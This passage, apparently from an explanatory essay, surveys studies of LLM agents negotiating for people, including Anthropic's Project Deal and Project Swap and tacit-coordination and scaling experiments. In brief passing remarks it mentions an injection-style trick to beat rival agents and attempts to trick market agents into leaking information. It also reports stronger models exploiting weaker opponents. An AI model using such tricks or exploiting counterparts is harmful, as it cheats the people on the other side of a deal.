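The competition ranked agents by how they did against the other entrants, so the ranking could change with different entrants. The table shows the average payoff of two hypothetical agents, one hard and one soft, against each type of opponent.

| | Opponent: hard | Opponent: soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard agent** | 0 | 7 |
| **Soft agent** | 2 | 5 |

If a tenth of the entrants are hard, a hard agent averages 6.3 and a soft one 4.7, so a hard agent wins the tournament. If four fifths are hard, soft agents do better, averaging 2.6 against 1.4 for hard ones. The success of warm agents in the competition may therefore depend partly on how many hard agents they met. A hard agent might do well again if every other owner read the results and chose a warm one.

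Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues deal with this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* by analysing the game that owners play when they choose their agents. They estimate its payoffs by having the models bargain with each other, find its equilibria and evaluate the models at those equilibria. In the invented example, the equilibrium is an even mixture of hard and soft agents, where both types average 3.5. An agent that does badly against this mixture is a poor choice even if it would win against weak opponents.

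In the experiments, two agents divide a set of items. The agents value the items differently, and each knows only its own values. Each also has an outside option if they fail to agree. The most effective negotiator was o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It also scored best on most of the social measures, which are based on both agents' results. Among the models tested, bargaining well for oneself therefore went together with producing good joint results.

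When facing a rigid hardliner, some agents based on Claude 3.7 accepted offers worth less than their outside option in about half of turns. These agents would have been better off not negotiating, but a count of agreements would still record each deal as a success.

The agent makes this mistake even though it knows what the offer is worth to it and what it would get by leaving. A short program could compare the two numbers and stop the agent from accepting any offer worth less than leaving. The hardliner could still push the agent down to its outside option, where it would gain nothing from the deal.

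The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may not share the weakness. The method also considers only a fixed list of agents. In equilibrium, no owner gains by switching to another agent on the list, but an owner might still gain by writing a new one, perhaps with a trick like Inject+Voss's.

### A market with real goods

In most of these experiments, an agent's payoffs are numbers in its instructions, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their actual belongings. Each person received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell in an interview of less than ten minutes. The agents then posted listings and haggled without further human involvement.

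The company ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the Opus-only runs was real, and people exchanged the goods afterward. In that run, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about 5.4 per participant, counting both purchases and sales.

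| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| **Deals completed per person** | 2.07 more |
| **Price received for the same item** | $2.68 higher |
| **Price paid for the same item** | $2.45 lower |
| **Chance that a listed item sells** | About 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

The average price was about $20, so each price effect is roughly an eighth of the average price. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller, and on $38 when Haiku did.

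The extra $27 for the bike is a transfer from the buyer to the seller. The bike is sold either way, so the total gain from the trade is the same. The two extra deals per person could be an increase in efficiency, or they could be sales that Opus agents took from Haiku agents. Project Deal did not compare the final allocation of goods with the best possible one, so its results are mostly about how the gains were divided.

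The participants with weaker agents did not appear to notice. Participants ranked the results of all four runs without knowing which model they had in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair.

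This is only modest evidence that people cannot tell the difference, because the survey was too small to distinguish complete indifference from a clear majority preference for Opus's deals. If all 28 people had ranked their two runs by tossing a coin, 17 or more would have put Opus first about 17 per cent of the time. People were also comparing whole bundles, and someone may reasonably prefer a lamp they like at a poor price to a bargain they don't want.

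In Project Deal, telling agents to negotiate aggressively had little effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the difference was not significant after accounting for these higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Instructions did separate the winners from the losers in the competition, but its entrants all used the same model and had spent days refining their instructions, while Project Deal compared two very different models and relied on a brief interview.

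The market was also friendly, with colleagues buying from each other using money their employer had given them. Anthropic notes that agents in a commercial market might face attempts to trick them into revealing information or taking unwanted actions. Project Deal did not test how its agents would respond to such attempts.

### Agents that misunderstand their owners

One participant in Project Deal had little use for the snowboard his agent successfully negotiated for, because it was identical to the one he already owned. A negotiation that is efficient given what the agents think their owners want can still be wasteful for the owners.

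Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, tested how well agents infer their owners' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Each employee also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's.

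The agent's ranking of the ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45. A random ranking would agree on half. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent with this accuracy could still make many bad trades.

Suppose two people each own a book and each has an agent with an independent 61 per cent chance of correctly identifying which of the two books its owner prefers. If each person prefers the other's book, both agents will favour a swap only 37 per cent of the time. If each prefers their own, both agents will still favour a swap 15 per cent of the time. The harm is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because an agent is more likely to confuse two books that its owner likes about equally.

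The researchers concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. The researchers then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did.

A market like this has a clear theoretical benchmark. If everybody brings one book and can rank all the books without ties, there is exactly one allocation where no group could trade among themselves and make someone in the group better off without making another member worse off. A procedure called top trading cycles finds it. Everyone points to the person who has their favourite book, which always creates at least one closed loop (a person who points to themselves counts as one). Each person in a loop takes the book they pointed to and leaves, and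 the rest repeat the procedure with the remaining books.

Haggling in pairs can miss this allocation. Suppose Ann's favourite is Ben's book, Ben's is Carl's and Carl's is Ann's, and each of them ranks their own book second. No two of them can agree on a swap, because one would have to accept their least favourite. A three-way swap gives all of them their favourite. But if the agents supply rankings with many errors, top trading cycles produces an allocation that is stable under those rankings, while their owners may still want to trade again.

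### Choosing without talking

In the experiments described so far, the agents could make offers and reply to them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) removed communication and studied whether models and people expect the same division. In one of their tests, the Bargaining Table, two players and some disks are on a board of 81 squares. Each player separately assigns every disk to themselves or the other player. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If not, both lose a fifth of its value.

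A disk worth 10 therefore gives these payoffs.

| | Column claims it | Column gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Row claims it** | −2, −2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row gives it up** | 0, 10 | −2, −2 |

Each disk is a small bargaining problem, like the choice between the two concerts. Five disks give 32 pure-strategy equilibria. The players do badly without a shared idea of who should get which disk. In the mixed equilibrium for a single disk, each player claims it with probability 6/7 and expects to lose about 0.29. Both claim it 73 per cent of the time.

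The players can coordinate by giving each disk to the player closest to it on the board. Distance does not affect the payoffs, but it makes this division stand out. Thomas Schelling called such solutions focal points.

The researchers tested two sizes of GPT-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, against the recorded choices of university students from a 2020 study. The table shows average payoffs.

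| Model and instructions | Model | Human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model, basic instructions** | 28.47 | 18.81 | 47.28 |
| **Small model, told to be greedy** | 25.25 | 15.00 | 40.25 |
| **Small model, told to cooperate** | 29.93 | 18.10 | 48.03 |
| **Large model, basic instructions** | 28.53 | 32.03 | 60.56 |
| **Large model, told to be greedy** | 27.32 | 31.51 | 58.83 |
| **Large model, told to cooperate** | 29.10 | 32.89 | 61.99 |

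With the basic instructions, the large model raised the total by 28 per cent, and almost all of the increase went to the human. This may be because the small model claimed more disks. It would have won some that the human gave up, offsetting its penalties on those that both claimed, while the human lost out in both cases. Both models earned less when told to be greedy, and so did their human partners.

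Giving the models more time to reason did not clearly help. This makes sense, since a player cannot calculate from the payoffs which equilibrium the other player expects. In a separate test, where players had purely common interests and had to pick the same answer from a list, the large model often made an arbitrary choice after longer reasoning, such as picking the first option.

In those common-interest tests, models from the same family also coordinated better than mixed groups did, because their answers varied less. Experiments that pair a model with copies of itself may therefore make coordination look easier than it would be between agents from different companies. The separately trained reinforcement learners in Stastny and colleagues' concert game had even more trouble coordinating with each other.

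The Bargaining Table does not test the model against a strategic opponent, because the students had made their choices years earlier and could not respond to the model or learn how it plays. In a single round, an opponent who knew that the model assigns disks by distance could do no better than accept that division. Over many rounds, the opponent could claim every disk and wait for the model to concede, and these experiments do not show how long the model would hold out.

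### More efficient and less equal

The product of two agents' gains does not distinguish wasted surplus from unequal division. If the agents waste a fifth of the possible surplus and split the rest equally, each gains 0.4 and the product is 0.16. The product is also 0.16 if they capture all of the surplus and split it 80 to 20. When the product falls, as it did for Grok 4.7 when Erdogan and colleagues gave it full information, we also have to look at the total gain to know what went wrong.

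*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* measured agents' joint gain and its division separately in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents allocated items, negotiated treaties or divided a shared budget, in groups of up to ten. The study ranked the models by their ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. More capable models achieved more of the possible joint gain but also took more from weaker opponents. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models.

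The other experiments mostly fit this pattern on efficiency. The larger GPT-oss model wasted less than the smaller one, and o3-mini did well for itself and for the pair. But an agent's negotiating skill cannot make up for missing information about what its owner wants, which was the main problem in Project Swap. Greater capability also doesn't reliably bring deals close to the frontier, since GPT-5.4 reached it only about one time in seven.

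The evidence on how agents divide the gains is more mixed. Opus got better prices than Haiku, but when GPT-oss improved, its human partner gained far more than it did. This may be because the rules differ in what they let a stronger player do. In haggling, a skilled agent can keep pressing a weaker one for a better price. In the Bargaining Table game, it cannot make a counteroffer, and claiming a disk that the other player also wants leaves both worse off. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* likewise found that gaps in capability affected treaty negotiations less than the other two games.

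The inequality may persist even if all agents become more rational. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) questions the common assumption that better reasoning will lead negotiating agents to equilibrium and therefore to fair outcomes. It also warns that differences in capability could let some agents prey on others. Agents that reach equilibrium could still make very unequal deals, as Nash's demand game shows.

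Giving both sides the same model removes one source of inequality, and a platform could require it, as Madmon and Tennenholtz propose for other choices of agent. The owners would still differ in their fallback points and in how well they briefed their agents. In the competition, where every agent ran on the same model, differences in instructions alone produced clear winners and losers.
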